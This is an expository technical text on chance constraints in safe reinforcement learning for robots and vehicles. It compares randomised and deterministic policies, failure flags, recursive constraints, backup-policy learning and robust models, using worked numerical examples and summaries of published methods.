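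A less obvious drawback is that the new policy's failures can be more harmful. In these experiments, a run fails if the robot enters a forbidden area or doesn't reach the target within 15 steps. The standard policy mostly fails by staying near the start, which is harmless. The new policy fails while squeezing past forbidden areas, and Schmid and colleagues describe these failures as "collateral damage". If the forbidden area were a flight of stairs, some robots that would have stayed near the start under the standard policy would fall down the stairs under the new one. The designer should have defined missing the target and falling as separate failures.

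The new objective also doesn't always reward extra safety. In the one-step example, the two policies score equally because a quarter of all runs can count as successes at a cost of 1 under either. Schmid and colleagues suggest breaking such ties by maximising the probability of a successful run that *counts*, but here that probability is also 25% for both policies, so a designer would have to maximise the plain probability of success instead. Schmid and colleagues found no measurable ties in problems with more than a few steps.

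A cruder remedy is to keep the chance constraint and add a penalty for failure to the cost. In the one-step example, with a penalty of k, giving up has an expected cost of k and trying has an expected cost of 1 + k/2, so trying has the lower expected cost whenever k is above 2. As usual with penalties, the size needed depends on the other costs. But if the designer sets it too low, the chance constraint still prevents the failure probability from exceeding δ.

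### Drawing lots

Suppose the delivery vehicle can take a direct route that earns 12 points and fails with probability 0.1, or a detour that earns 8 and fails with probability 0.01. The limit is 0.05. If the vehicle always has to take the same route, only the detour is allowed. If it may draw lots before each trip, it can take the direct route with probability 4/9 and the detour with probability 5/9:

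4/9 × 0.1 + 5/9 × 0.01 = 0.05

This meets the limit exactly and raises the average reward from 8 to 9.8.

Schmid and colleagues proved in 2023 that a single draw of this kind is enough to solve the standard problem. Each policy without randomness is a point on a graph of expected cost against failure probability. Drawing between two policies can produce any point on the straight line between them. The point with the lowest expected cost within the limit is always either one of the original points or on a line between two of them, so the system never has to choose among more than two policies.

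In a 2024 example from Schmid and colleagues, a robot has to reach a target with probability at least 0.6. The best solution chooses at random, at the start of each run, between a policy that succeeds in 64.04% of runs and one that succeeds in 51.72%. It selects the safer policy with probability (60 − 51.72)/(64.04 − 51.72), or about 0.67, which makes the overall success rate exactly 60%. The remaining third of runs start with a 48% chance of failure, although the limit across all runs is 40%.

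Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, move the random draw from the start of the run to each state. Whenever the system is in a safe state, their constraint requires it to stay safe for the next T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. A *flipping-based policy* picks two actions for each state and tosses a weighted coin to choose between them. They prove that some policy of this form is optimal, provided the rewards and dynamics are continuous and a few technical conditions hold. At δ = 0 the coin is unnecessary, because mixing a risky action with a safe one still leaves a failure probability above zero.

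In the first experiment, a policy moves a point from one corner of a map to a goal, past several dangerous regions. The deterministic and randomised policies both violated the constraint in 17% of runs. The deterministic policy took a detour and earned a mean reward of 0.87. The randomised policy earned 1.83 because it cut through the gap between the regions on some runs and offset the risk by taking a more cautious detour on the others. The advantage disappears when the allowed failure probability reaches around 22%, because a deterministic policy can then take the gap every time.

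Shen and colleagues then tried the idea on Safety Gym with existing algorithms, which limit expected cost instead of failure probability. Flipping increased the reward only where the curve of reward against the cost limit bends upwards. Where the curve bends downwards, an intermediate policy is at least as good as a mixture of two extremes.

The procedure in these later tests does not match the theory. The theorem averages the failure probabilities of two complete policies, which is correct if the system draws one policy at the start and keeps to it. The published procedure draws again at every step. A vehicle can safely pass a parked lorry on the left or on the right, but if it redraws halfway past, it may switch sides and hit the lorry.

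Although some trips carry twice the stated risk, the overall crash rate is still the stated 5%. Of 9,000 trips, about 4,000 take the direct route and have 400 crashes, and 5,000 take the detour and have 50. The total is 450, exactly 5% of trips, so a regulator who wants to limit the total has no reason to object.

A passenger might object to having the route chosen at random. Before the draw her risk is 5%, but by the time she gets in, the vehicle may already have selected the 10% route. The draw doesn't spread the risk for people who live along that route either, because all of its failures happen on their street. If the vehicle injures someone, the company has to explain that it knew of a safer route but used a random draw that selected the riskier one. In *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2022) require policies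 without randomness for the sake of explainability.

A designer who shares these worries can apply the limit after the draw, so that no trip may begin on a policy with a failure probability above 0.05. In the route example, this reduces the score by 1.8 points per trip. It also solves the one-step example, where always trying is the only policy that meets the limit without a draw.

In longer runs, however, a policy can use randomness in the environment instead of a coin. For example, it could take the direct route whenever the first traffic light is green, which would give the same result as the coin if the light were green 4/9 of the time. A ban on randomised policies doesn't prevent this, because the policy's action depends only on what the vehicle observes.

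### After the first failure

Under a joint chance constraint, only the first failure in a run counts. The 2023 method of Schmid and colleagues gives a bonus to each run that is still safe at the end, and looks for the policy with the lowest cost after subtracting the bonus. Once the flag records a failure, the run can no longer earn the bonus, so the best policy from then on is the one the system would follow if it had no safety constraint.

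A chance constraint on whether any failure occurs doesn't count failures after the first. This is irrelevant for a vehicle that is wrecked by its first failure, but it matters for the warehouse robot, which can enter a forbidden aisle and carry on working. Suppose the robot makes 20 trips per shift, and the aisle saves two minutes on each. With δ = 0.01, the policy that saves the most time chooses at random, at the start of every shift, whether to use the aisle. In 99% of shifts, the robot never enters it. In the other 1%, it uses the aisle on all 20 trips, because entries after the first don't raise the shift's probability of failure. This policy meets the constraint exactly, even though the robot fails deliberately and as often as the constraint allows.

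The robot also gains more from failing deliberately because it no longer has to obey the rule afterwards. An entry on the first trip saves 40 minutes over the shift, compared with two minutes if the robot had to obey the rule again.

The objective that counts only successful runs removes this motive, because time saved in a failed shift doesn't count. But safety during the rest of a failed shift doesn't count either, so the robot gains nothing by leaving the aisle. The constraint used by Shen and colleagues applies again once the system returns to a safe state, but it doesn't require the robot to leave the aisle.

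The simplest remedy is to stop the robot at its first entry. This also discourages entry, because the rest of the shift's work is left undone. The real robot has to stop too. If the designer ends only the simulated run at the first failure, a real robot that carries on will be following a policy that nobody trained for that situation.

Where stopping is impossible or dangerous, the designer can add a limit on the expected number of entries, which counts repeated failures. With a limit of 0.01 expected entries per shift, the robot could use the aisle all day in at most one shift in 2,000.

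### When the risk rises during a run

The failure probability at the start of a run is an average over all the ways the run could go. A policy can therefore meet the limit at the start and later reach a state from which failure is much more likely than the limit allows.

Suppose the delivery vehicle meets fog on 10% of its trips. If it drives on, it crashes with probability 0.4. It can also wait, which is safe but means that it doesn't deliver. On clear trips, the crash probability is 0.01. A policy of always driving on has a total crash probability of

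0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.049

Driving on through fog keeps the overall probability of failure within the limit of 0.05, although the risk once fog has come down would be unacceptable to anyone in the vehicle. If each delivery earns 20 points, driving on earns an average of 19.0 points per trip and waiting earns 17.8, so the optimiser will choose to drive on.

Measuring risk only from the start lets the system take risks where they bring the most reward, while the company still has no more crashes than it agreed to. That is a reasonable argument for it, but it treats all trips as interchangeable. A passenger travelling in fog faces a higher risk, and other people's safer trips in clear weather do nothing to reduce it. If the vehicle has information that puts the risk at 40%, and could use it to stop, a limit that ignores the information is hard to defend.

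A system usually cannot meet the limit at every state. For example, a car that is already skidding towards a wall may have no action that keeps the probability of a crash below 5%. Lee and colleagues therefore use a two-part rule. In each state, the system takes the best-performing action that meets the limit. If no action meets it, the system takes the one with the lowest failure probability, regardless of performance. Under this rule, the vehicle in the fog would wait, and the total crash probability would fall to 0.009.

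The rule is harder to apply than it sounds, because the risk of an action depends on what the system does afterwards. Lee and colleagues show this with four states in a row: a failure state, two ordinary states and a goal. In the first ordinary state, the system can head left towards failure or right towards the goal. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in the opposite direction otherwise. In the second, its only action leads to the goal with probability 0.3 and back to the first ordinary state with probability 0.7. The system loses 1 point per step, and the failure probability must be at most 0.85.

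Going left ends the run sooner because it leads to failure. If the system goes left once and right on every later visit, it fails with probability 0.82, so left looks acceptable. But a policy without memory that chooses left has to go left on *every* visit, which raises the failure probability to 0.89. Because this is too high, a simple learning algorithm switches to right. It then calculates the risk of going left once, gets 0.82 again, and switches back, repeating the cycle for ever.

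Their remedy, *recursive constraints*, requires an action to pass the current check and every earlier one, so once left has failed it stays excluded. The algorithm settles on right, with a failure probability of 0.59. For larger problems, they check the risk over one step, then two, and so on, and keep only the actions that pass at every length. They compared this with the simple method on a grid world in which half of all moves go in a random direction. For a wide range of limits around 0.8, the simple method kept switching between policies and classed some unsafe ones as safe. The recursive version stopped switching and had no violations.

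Stability has a price. An action that fails one check can't come back, even if a later policy would make it acceptable. In the small example, going left on the first visit and right afterwards meets the limit at every point in the run, with an expected discounted length of 1.85 steps instead of 2.99. The system would need only one bit of memory to do this, but the method searches only for policies without memory. (A designer may not miss that policy much, since it saves time by failing more often.)

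A limit on the probability of failure at every state must cover the rest of the run. Shen and colleagues limit only the probability of failure within the next T steps, so the risk can build up as it does under a stage-wise limit. With T = 10 and δ = 0.05, the probability of at least one failure in 1,000 steps can exceed 99%. A system that replans every few minutes, with a new limit of δ for each plan, has the same problem. For a run with a known end, the designer can keep a limit on the whole run alongside the limit at each state.

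### Separate limits for graver failures

If a single probability limit covers every collision, from a scraped bumper to a dead cyclist, the optimiser will allow whichever collisions let it earn the most reward in the runs without a collision, regardless of severity.

Separate limits for different failures prevent the worst of this. The warehouse robot could have a limit of 0.01 on the probability of entering the forbidden aisle and a limit of 0.0001 on the probability of injuring someone. The injury limit needs its own flag, which entering the aisle doesn't set, so this limit still constrains the robot afterwards. The delivery robot could have a loose limit on missed deliveries and a much stricter one on falls, which would stop it from treating the two as equivalent.

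The restraint may be weaker than it looks. The robot enters the aisle in at most 1% of shifts. If it injured someone in 1% of those shifts, and never otherwise, the overall probability of an injury would be 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is still within the limit. But a worker in the aisle when the robot entered would face a risk a hundred times higher than that limit. To protect that worker, the designer has to limit the probability of an injury *given* that the robot has entered the aisle, and choose this limit as if entry were certain.

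## Computing or learning a policy that meets the constraint

How a designer finds the best policy under a chance constraint depends mainly on whether the transition probabilities are known. If they are, a computer can work out the policy before the system acts. Otherwise the system has to learn from experience, which may include failures.

### Putting a price on failure

When the designer knows the probabilities, the standard tool is *dynamic programming*. It finds the best action for every state at the last step, then uses those values to find the best actions one step earlier, and so on back to the start. The 2023 method of Schmid and colleagues extends it to joint chance constraints in five steps:

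1. Add a failure flag to the state, or the accumulated cost if failure means exceeding a budget.
2. Check the two extreme policies. If the policy with the highest return already fails with probability at most δ, it is the answer. If even the safest policy fails more often than that, no policy is feasible.
3. Otherwise, pick a price λ for failure and solve backwards for the policy that maximises expected return minus λ times the failure probability.
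4. If this policy fails too often, raise λ. If not, lower it. Each trial halves the range in which the right λ can be.
5. When the range is small enough, take the policies from its two ends and choose between them at random before each run, with odds that make the overall failure probability exactly δ.

The penalty λ resembles the fixed penalties discussed earlier, except that the designer chooses δ and the search finds the corresponding λ. If every reward doubles, the search finds the same policy, with λ twice as large.

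A vehicle with two stretches of road ahead illustrates the whole procedure. Driving a stretch fast earns 2 points whether or not the vehicle fails, but it fails with probability 0.1, which ends the run. Driving a stretch slowly earns 1 point and never fails.

| Plan | Expected return | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, then slow | 2 | 0 |
| Slow, then fast | 3 | 0.10 |
| Fast, then slow | 2.9 | 0.10 |
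| Fast, then fast | 3.8 | 0.19 |

Let λ be 9.5, so that a 0.1 chance of failure costs 0.95 points. On the second stretch, fast is worth 2 − 0.95 = 1.05 and slow is worth 1, so the vehicle should drive fast if it gets that far. On the first stretch, the two choices are worth

slow: 1 + 1.05 = 2.05

fast: 2 − 0.95 + 0.9 × 1.05 = 1.995

The solution is to go slowly on the first stretch and fast on the second, which gives a return of 3 and a failure probability of 0.10. It is better to take the risk on the second stretch because the vehicle has no later reward to lose if it fails there.

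If δ is 0.10, the search is over. If δ is 0.15, this plan leaves a third of the allowance unused, so λ is too high. Schmid and colleagues use a starting range from zero to the difference in return between the two extreme policies, divided by the difference between δ and the lowest possible failure probability. Here that is (3.8 − 2)/0.15, or 12. The first trial, at λ = 6, gives fast, then fast, which fails too often. The second, at λ = 9, gives slow, then fast again. No value of λ produces a plan in between, because the solution jumps from one to the other at about 8.89. The optimum is therefore a mixture, with probability 4/9 for slow, then fast, and 5/9 for fast, then fast:

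4/9 × 0.10 + 5/9 × 0.19 = 0.15

4/9 × 3 + 5/9 × 3.8 ≈ 3.44

In larger problems the search rarely finds exactly the right pair so soon, but after M halvings the mixture's return is below the best achievable return by at most (1/4)(1/2)^M times the width of the starting range. In this example, that is 0.003 points after ten halvings.

The proof that this works relies on the random draw. A designer who forbids the draw gets a return of 3 instead of 3.44, and the search may also miss the best remaining plan. Suppose a third way of driving made possible a plan with a return of 3.2 and a failure probability of 0.14. Without a draw, this would be the best plan for δ = 0.15. But it beats the slow-then-fast plan only if λ is below 5, and the fast-then-fast plan only if λ is above 12, so the search won't select it at any value of λ.

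### Charging once or at every unsafe step

An older method, from Ono and colleagues' 2015 paper on robotic space exploration, also searches for the right λ but doesn't use the flag. It applies a penalty of λ at every step in an unsafe state, so the penalty depends only on the present state. Like any policy found by limiting the expected number of unsafe steps, the resulting policy is safe enough but may be much too cautious.

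Schmid and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed for 20 steps while random disturbances push it. Its cost at each step is its squared distance from a target point. They adjusted λ for each method until both policies were safe in 90% of runs. The flag-based policy then had an average cost of 7,260, compared with 7,580 for the policy based on per-step penalties.

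That 4% saving comes from the runs that have already failed. Under the per-step penalty, a vehicle that strays into the forbidden area leaves as fast as it can, because each further step there adds another λ. Under the flag-based policy, it carries on through the area, because further steps there add no penalty. If more time in the forbidden area does more harm, the per-step policy is the better choice, even without the saving.

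The gap is much larger when the lowest-cost positions are forbidden. For a required success rate of 60%, the cost was 4,122 with the flag and 5,822 with the older method, and for a required rate of 10%, it was 1,522 and 4,113. Calculating the older method's failure probabilities exactly, instead of bounding them with Boole's inequality, reduced the 4,113 to 3,330. So about 30% of that gap came from overestimating the risk, and the rest from optimising against the wrong penalty.

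Penalizing each unsafe step can favor the more dangerous of two policies. In a three-step example from Schmid and colleagues, one policy becomes unsafe at the first step with probability 0.1 and stays unsafe. Another becomes unsafe at the last step with probability 0.2. The expected penalties are 0.3λ and 0.2λ, so if the policies are otherwise equal, the older method picks the second policy, which is twice as likely to fail, however high λ is.

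The last example is a fishery. The aim is to catch as much as possible over 100 periods while keeping the stock above 13 units throughout with probability at least 0.75. Below about that level, the stock almost never recovers. The older method finds no feasible policy when it checks safety with Boole's inequality. When it uses exact probabilities instead, its policy catches 121.69 units, compared with 130.13 for the flag-based method.

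Both policies achieve their results by deliberately destroying the fish stock in some runs. The flag-based policy fishes out whatever is left once the stock is in serious danger. The older policy does the same near the end, when few steps remain to count against the constraint. Neither policy takes into account what happens after period 100. If people will still need the fish then, the designer has to include that in the objective or extend the horizon.

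### What the extra memory costs

The flag adds little computation, because the policy to follow after a failure doesn't depend on λ and has to be computed only once. The number of original states is a bigger problem. Schmid and colleagues divided their vehicle's positions into a 50 by 50 grid, which is manageable. A robot arm with six joints, each recorded at 50 angles, has 15.6 billion combinations even without the flag.

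Recording an accumulated cost takes more memory than recording a flag. For a vehicle that can be at any of 100 junctions and has a repair budget of 20,000 dollars, recording total repair spending in whole dollars gives about 2 million states, while recording it in thousands gives 2,100. Coarser records save a lot of computing, but rounding each repair up makes the plan too cautious, and rounding down allows the vehicle to exceed its budget.

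McMahan and Zhu study this problem in its strictest form, the *anytime constraint*, under which the running total must never exceed the budget B at any point:

Pr[c₁ + … + c_k ≤ B for every step k] = 1

A policy without access to the running total can be arbitrarily worse than one with it, even with one state, two actions and two steps. For example, suppose a vehicle must never run out of fuel. It starts with 3 litres, and its first trip uses 1 or 2 litres with equal probability. A second trip would earn 10 points and use 2 litres. With a fuel gauge, the vehicle can make the second trip half the time and earn 5 points on average. Without a gauge, it can never make the second trip, because it might run out, so it earns nothing.

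One solution is to build a list of pairs, each made up of a state and a total, starting from the initial state with a total of zero. For each pair, the algorithm considers only actions that can't push the total over the budget, whatever the outcome, and adds every pair they can lead to. Some pairs may still be dead ends, with no permitted action left. The result is an unconstrained MDP that any standard planning or learning algorithm can solve. The policy needn't be randomised here, because for every randomised policy that keeps to the budget, there is a deterministic one that also does so and has at least the same return.

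The list can become enormous, and McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, so a fast method for every case would also solve a large family of famously difficult problems. Their proof uses the *knapsack problem*, in which someone chooses items for a bag of limited capacity to maximise their total value. As an MDP, it has one state and two actions, to pack the next item or leave it. The reward is the item's value and the cost is its weight. With two or more budgets, it is NP-hard to find any policy that keeps to them all, even one with a mediocre return.

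These results also apply to chance constraints that limit the probability of exceeding a budget. If costs are never negative and δ is zero, such a constraint is the same as the anytime constraint.

The exact method is fast when costs have few digits, because the number of possible totals stays small. Otherwise, the designer can let the total reach B + ε, for a small ε, and merge totals that are close together. McMahan and Zhu round costs down when they merge, which preserves the best possible return but can let the total exceed B. They also have a version that keeps strictly to B, with a weaker guarantee on the return. A small overspend may be fine for a repair budget, but for a fuel tank the designer would have to set B slightly below the tank's real capacity.

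### Learning behind a backup policy

SAILR, an algorithm by Wagener and colleagues, aims to keep a learning system safe during training and afterwards. It requires a *backup policy* that is reasonably safe from the starting state, although this policy may be useless at the actual task. For a robot that has to stay inside a region, braking to a halt is a good backup.

It also needs an estimate q(s, a) of the probability of failure, with later failures discounted, if the system takes action a in state s and then hands over to the backup. Training repeats these steps:

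1. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm proposes a policy, and the system starts to follow it.
2. Before each action, SAILR compares q(s, a) with the same estimate for letting the backup act now.
3. If the proposed action is worse by more than a threshold η, the backup takes over.
4. SAILR records the run as if the blocked action had led to a dead end with a reward of −1 and nothing afterwards.
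5. The learning algorithm improves its policy on these altered records, which describe a *surrogate* problem with no constraint.

After training, the designer removes the backup and deploys the learned policy alone.

Comparing the two estimates works better than putting a fixed cap on q(s, a). For example, the system may reach a state where the backup itself fails with probability 0.30 and the proposed action would raise this to 0.31. A cap of 0.1 would block the action, although switching to the backup would lower the probability of failure by only 0.01. With η = 0.05, SAILR allows the action and the system continues learning.

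During training, the discounted failure probability of each run is at most

q(start, backup) + (η + σ)/(1 − γ)

where σ allows for estimates that aren't cautious enough. (The bound also has a cap that matters only for large errors.) The division by 1 − γ makes this stricter than it looks. With γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.001 adds 0.1 to the permitted failure probability, so a designer who can spare only 0.01 needs a threshold of 0.0001 and perfect estimates.

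After training, the bound grows by ε, the amount by which the learned policy's return falls short of the best return in the surrogate problem. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, returns can be as high as 100. A policy that falls 1 point short of the best would normally be considered excellent, but it adds 1 to the bound on a probability, which makes the guarantee meaningless. A larger penalty reduces this increase, because ε is divided by the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 100, a shortfall of 1 point adds only 0.01.

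The drawback of intervening is that the system never explores what would happen after a blocked action. With a penalty of 1, the learned policy can do worse than any other policy by up to 200 times the discounted probability that the other policy would trigger the backup, plus ε. If the best policy would trigger it with probability 0.01, the learned policy could score up to 2 points lower, plus ε, out of a possible 100.

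Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR against three methods based on expected-cost limits, using two simulated tasks. In one, a point-shaped robot earns reward for circling at high speed but has to stay in a region narrower than the circle. In the other, a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah earns reward for speed but has to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. On the first task, every version of SAILR did better than the other methods in training safety, final safety and return. On the second, SAILR had "orders of magnitude fewer safety violations" in training, and its final returns were comparable to those of Constrained Policy Optimization, one of the three other methods.

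On the second task, one version used a simple rule of thumb about the height of the body part to decide when to intervene. It had no violations in training, but its policy was consistently unsafe once the backup was removed. Wagener and colleagues think the rule probably left some states with no permitted action. A learner can then do best by collecting rewards on the way to such a state and accepting the penalty there. In training the backup catches it every time, so the problem goes unnoticed until deployment. The versions that planned several steps ahead remained safe after the backup was removed.

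### Certifying many policies with the same data

Lu and Yi take a different approach that gives a guarantee only for the final policy. Their learner has a *generative model*, which means it can sample the next state after any action in any state. This requires a simulator or its equivalent, because the learner has to try every dangerous action as often as every safe one.

Lu and Yi draw the same number of samples for each state and action, and work out which transition probabilities are consistent with them. They then build a table, called a *Bellman distributional certificate*, of the probability of exceeding the budget from each state, remaining budget and time, working backwards and assuming the worst consistent probabilities at each step. If the data are representative, the certificate is valid for every policy at once, including one that the learner chooses after seeing the data. The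 learner therefore doesn't have to test policies one by one, drawing fresh samples after each failure. That would be infeasible even with 10 actions in each of 50 states, which give 10⁵⁰ policies without memory.

The set of consistent probabilities includes events that never occurred in the sample. This is essential when failures are rare, but it also means that showing a policy is safe can take many samples. For example, a system might have 1,000 state-action pairs, each with two possible outcomes, one of which is a crash. At 95% confidence, 10,000 samples of a pair without a crash are still consistent with a crash probability of 0.0019. Over 100 such steps, the worst-case failure probability is about 17%. With a million samples per pair, it falls to 0.24%.

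Leaving out constants and logarithms, the required number of samples for each state and action is

1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)

where ε is the permitted loss of return and ρ is the safety margin below δ. For γ = 0.99, ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.01, the first term is 4 million and the second 1 million. The first term is the same as for learning without any constraint, so in this example most of the data goes into finding a good policy and not into showing that it is safe. Lu and Yi also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

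The result covers the number of samples but not the computation. It assumes that each action has only a few possible next states and that a planner can find a nearly optimal policy among those with a valid certificate. Finding such a policy may be intractable. The tables are also large. For γ = 0.99 and a budget of 1, the theorem's settings require 1,407 time steps and about 12,800 budget levels, or 18 million entries for each original state. The method rounds every cost up, which in the worst case uses 11% of the budget. If no policy passes, the algorithm returns "unresolved" instead of its best guess.

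Lu and Yi's second algorithm is for systems too large for tables. It gradually improves a randomised policy using sampled runs and checks each policy it accepts on separate data, but it can converge to a policy that is only locally optimal. They tested their methods on synthetic problems and on energy storage in a standard 14-node model of an electricity grid.

### Small, safe updates for a humanoid and a drone

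Mestres and colleagues want to keep every policy during training close to the limit or below it, without a backup. Their method, RSGF-RL, adjusts the parameters of a neural network in small steps. Let V be the current failure probability minus δ, and ∇V the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest. The method takes the step ξ that is closest to the best direction for reward, subject to

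αV + ∇V·ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

with positive constants α and β. When the policy is comfortably safe, V is negative and the step may increase the risk a little. When the policy is exactly at the limit, V is zero and any step has to reduce the risk. When it is over the limit, the excess shrinks with each update. If it shrinks by 1% each time, it halves every 69 updates.

The learner has to estimate V and ∇V from sample runs, so the guarantee depends on the number of runs. Suppose the designer wants 95% confidence over 1,000 updates, with a sampling error of at most 0.01 in the failure probability. The theorem then requires more than 200,000 complete runs per update. It also requires an accurate estimate of ∇V, and the number of runs needed for that grows with the number of parameters in the network and can be far higher.

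Robotics teams commonly train with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses slightly biased estimates to make learning more stable. More runs don't remove this bias. Mestres and colleagues extend the theory to biased estimates and show that the excess failure probability stays below a bound that depends on the bias and the sampling error. A designer who can calculate that bound can subtract it from δ in advance.

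Mestres and colleagues then trained policies for two real robots, a Unitree G1 humanoid that performed whole-body movements and a small Crazyflie drone that flew between waypoints without colliding. Both policies worked on the hardware without further training. They acknowledge that this implementation doesn't meet some of the theorem's assumptions. The guarantee also applies only to the simulated robot. A successful flight is good evidence that the skill carries over to the real robot, but weak evidence that the real failure probability is below δ.

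### Where averages still stand in for probabilities

Expected-cost limits remain common even among people who want a chance constraint. When the transition probabilities are known, maximising return under an expected-cost limit is a *linear program*, which standard software solves reliably even when it is large. During learning, a cost that varies from step to step gives more information than a yes or no at the end of the run. Even SAILR's main experiments used a cost that rises as the robot approaches the unsafe region, which made the backup intervene earlier.

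CVaR has a similar use when failure means a high total cost. A CVaR constraint is stricter than the chance constraint it replaces, but CVaR changes with how far a bad run exceeds the budget, whereas the failure probability changes only when a run goes from within the budget to over it, or back.

Sometimes a limit on an average comes with a calculated bound on the failure probability. In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026), a robot starts without a model of its dynamics or information about which states are safe. It uses a sensor that detects whether nearby states are safe to learn a *barrier function* h, which is meant to be zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. It also learns several neural-network models of its dynamics. At each step, it simulates many plans,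 discards those in which the expected value of h falls too fast, and carries out the first action of the best remaining plan.

The condition limits only the expected value of h, so an unlucky disturbance can still push the robot out of the safe region. The probability of this depends on how much h varies. Suppose h starts at 0.9, its expected value never falls, and its standard deviation per step is at most 0.02. Over 100 steps, an earlier theorem that uses only h's range, −1 to 1, limits the failure probability to 27%. If the disturbances are normally distributed, a new theorem by Kaypak and colleagues lowers this limit to about 0.2%. Both bounds assume that h correctly marks the unsafe states and that the condition holds on the real robot, so there is no good reason to rely on them early in training, when the robot has learned little about either.

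Other methods accept violations during training and limit their total. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) puts a ceiling on the average cost of the action at each step. It assumes only that some safe policy exists from the starting state, and the learner doesn't have to know one. The learner begins by treating every action as possibly safe, then rules out actions as evidence accumulates that they cost too much or can lead to a state with no safe way to continue. The total excess over the ceiling, in which a low cost at one step can't offset an excess at another, grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of runs. Quadrupling the number of runs therefore roughly doubles the bound on the total and halves the bound on the average excess per run.

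This suits a system whose early mistakes are tolerable, such as a network that drops some calls while it learns, but not a vehicle on a public road. Even after learning, the limit applies to each step separately, so like any stage-wise limit it can allow a high probability of failure over a whole run.

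## Checking that the failure probability is below the limit

A computed failure probability is only as accurate as the model behind it. If the designer estimates that the delivery vehicle has a 0.001 probability of crashing on a slow stretch, but the true probability is 0.002, a trip of ten slow stretches has a crash probability of about 2%, not 1%. The designer can include uncertainty about such estimates in the calculation, but should also test the finished policy, because the calculation may leave out sources of error that nobody thought of.

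### A door that may never open

Suppose a robot goes through a door that shuts behind it, and has to come back the same way. The designer believes that the door either always opens from the far side or never does, and considers the two equally likely. Averaging these two models gives a door that opens with probability 0.5 on each try. Such a door would open at least once in ten tries with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. But under the designer's beliefs, the robot's chance of getting back is only 50%, because if the door doesn't open on the first try, it never will.

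Moldovan and Abbeel avoid this mistake in their definition of a δ-safe policy, where δ is the required probability of getting home, not a limit on failure. They calculate the probability of getting home under each model separately, then average the results, weighting each model by the designer's belief in it. For the door, this gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

The door is a simple version of one of Moldovan and Abbeel's three counterexamples to easier definitions. Another is against a definition that requires only that a way home exist in every possible model. If a robot drops into a pit with two tunnels, one leading home and the other a trap, and can't tell them apart, a way home certainly exists. The trip therefore counts as perfectly safe under this definition, but the robot gets home only half the time. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require one return policy, chosen without knowing which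 model is true. The third counterexample, described earlier, is against banning particular states or actions.

Under the stricter definition, even deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. In effect, the proof turns the way home into a row of gates, each with three doors. Whether a door opens depends on a yes/no variable that the robot can't see, and one variable may control doors at several gates. The robot has a chance of getting home only if some combination of values opens at least one door at every gate. Deciding whether such a combination exists is a well-known NP-hard problem called 3SAT.

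Moldovan and Abbeel get round this by using the averaged model after all, but with a penalty for uncertainty at every step:

σ(s, a) = Σ_{s′} E[min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a))]

Here P is the unknown transition probability and p is its average under the designer's beliefs. The penalty is zero if the designer is sure of P, and negative otherwise. With this penalty, the averaged model provably never overestimates the probability of return.

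It can understate it badly. At the door, P is 0 or 1 and p is 0.5, so the two outcomes (the door opens or stays shut) contribute −0.25 each, and σ is −0.5. If v is the bound on the probability of return with unlimited tries, then

v = −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × v

which gives v = 0, although the true probability is 0.5. Half the penalty would have given exactly 0.5. Moldovan and Abbeel noticed the same thing in their grid worlds, where the penalty was twice as large as it needed to be. In one of them, the robot's way back is blocked for one of the five possible heights of an unseen square. The true risk of getting stuck is 0.2, and their method puts it at 0.4.

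Given the bound, the remaining steps are standard. The algorithm first solves an ordinary MDP to find the return policy with the highest bound from each state. It then solves a constrained MDP to find the best exploration policy, using the bound as a second reward whose expected total must be at least δ. After each step, it updates its beliefs and plans again.

### A rover on Mars

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover that explores a real 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover can descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it can easily enter a crater that it can't leave. It starts with satellite measurements of the terrain's height and takes more accurate ones as it travels. After 15,000 steps, Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain had fallen, in units of entropy (a larger fall is better).

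| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover whose planner required a safety level of 0.98 but calculated it from the averaged model did just as poorly. Planning each step took about 5.9 seconds at the 0.98 level, compared with 1.6 seconds without a requirement. A level of 1.0 was impossible to meet.

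These results are good evidence that ignoring uncertainty can cause the task itself to fail. They are weaker evidence about whether 0.98 was the right value, because the experiment measured how much the rover learned, not how often it could have returned.

Such a probability is a degree of belief averaged over possible models, and the true model may be the same for every robot. Suppose a company sends 1,000 robots through identical doors, and there is a 2% chance of a design fault that keeps every door shut. Each robot is 0.98-safe, but the company will lose either all of its robots or none, rather than about 20.

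### Guarding against the worst model

A robust MDP is evaluated under the worst model in its uncertainty set, so the designer doesn't have to judge which models are likely. For the door, the worst model is the one in which it never opens, so the robot's guaranteed chance of return is zero. The guarantee stays at zero as long as that model is in the set, even if the designer thinks it has only a one-in-a-million chance of being correct.

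For a limit on failure probability, let u_h(s) be the highest failure probability from state s at step h under the least favourable model, when the policy is chosen to keep it low. It is 1 if the system has already failed. In every other state, the calculation works backwards from zero at the end of the run:

u_h(s) = min over a of max over P of Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) u_{h+1}(s′)

To check a given policy, the designer uses that policy's action instead of the minimum. Suppose the vehicle's crash probability on a slow stretch is between 0.0005 and 0.002. The calculation uses 0.002 for every slow stretch, so ten of them have a worst-case crash probability of 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or 2.0%. With δ = 0.01, the vehicle can now drive only five stretches slowly and has to wait for the rest.

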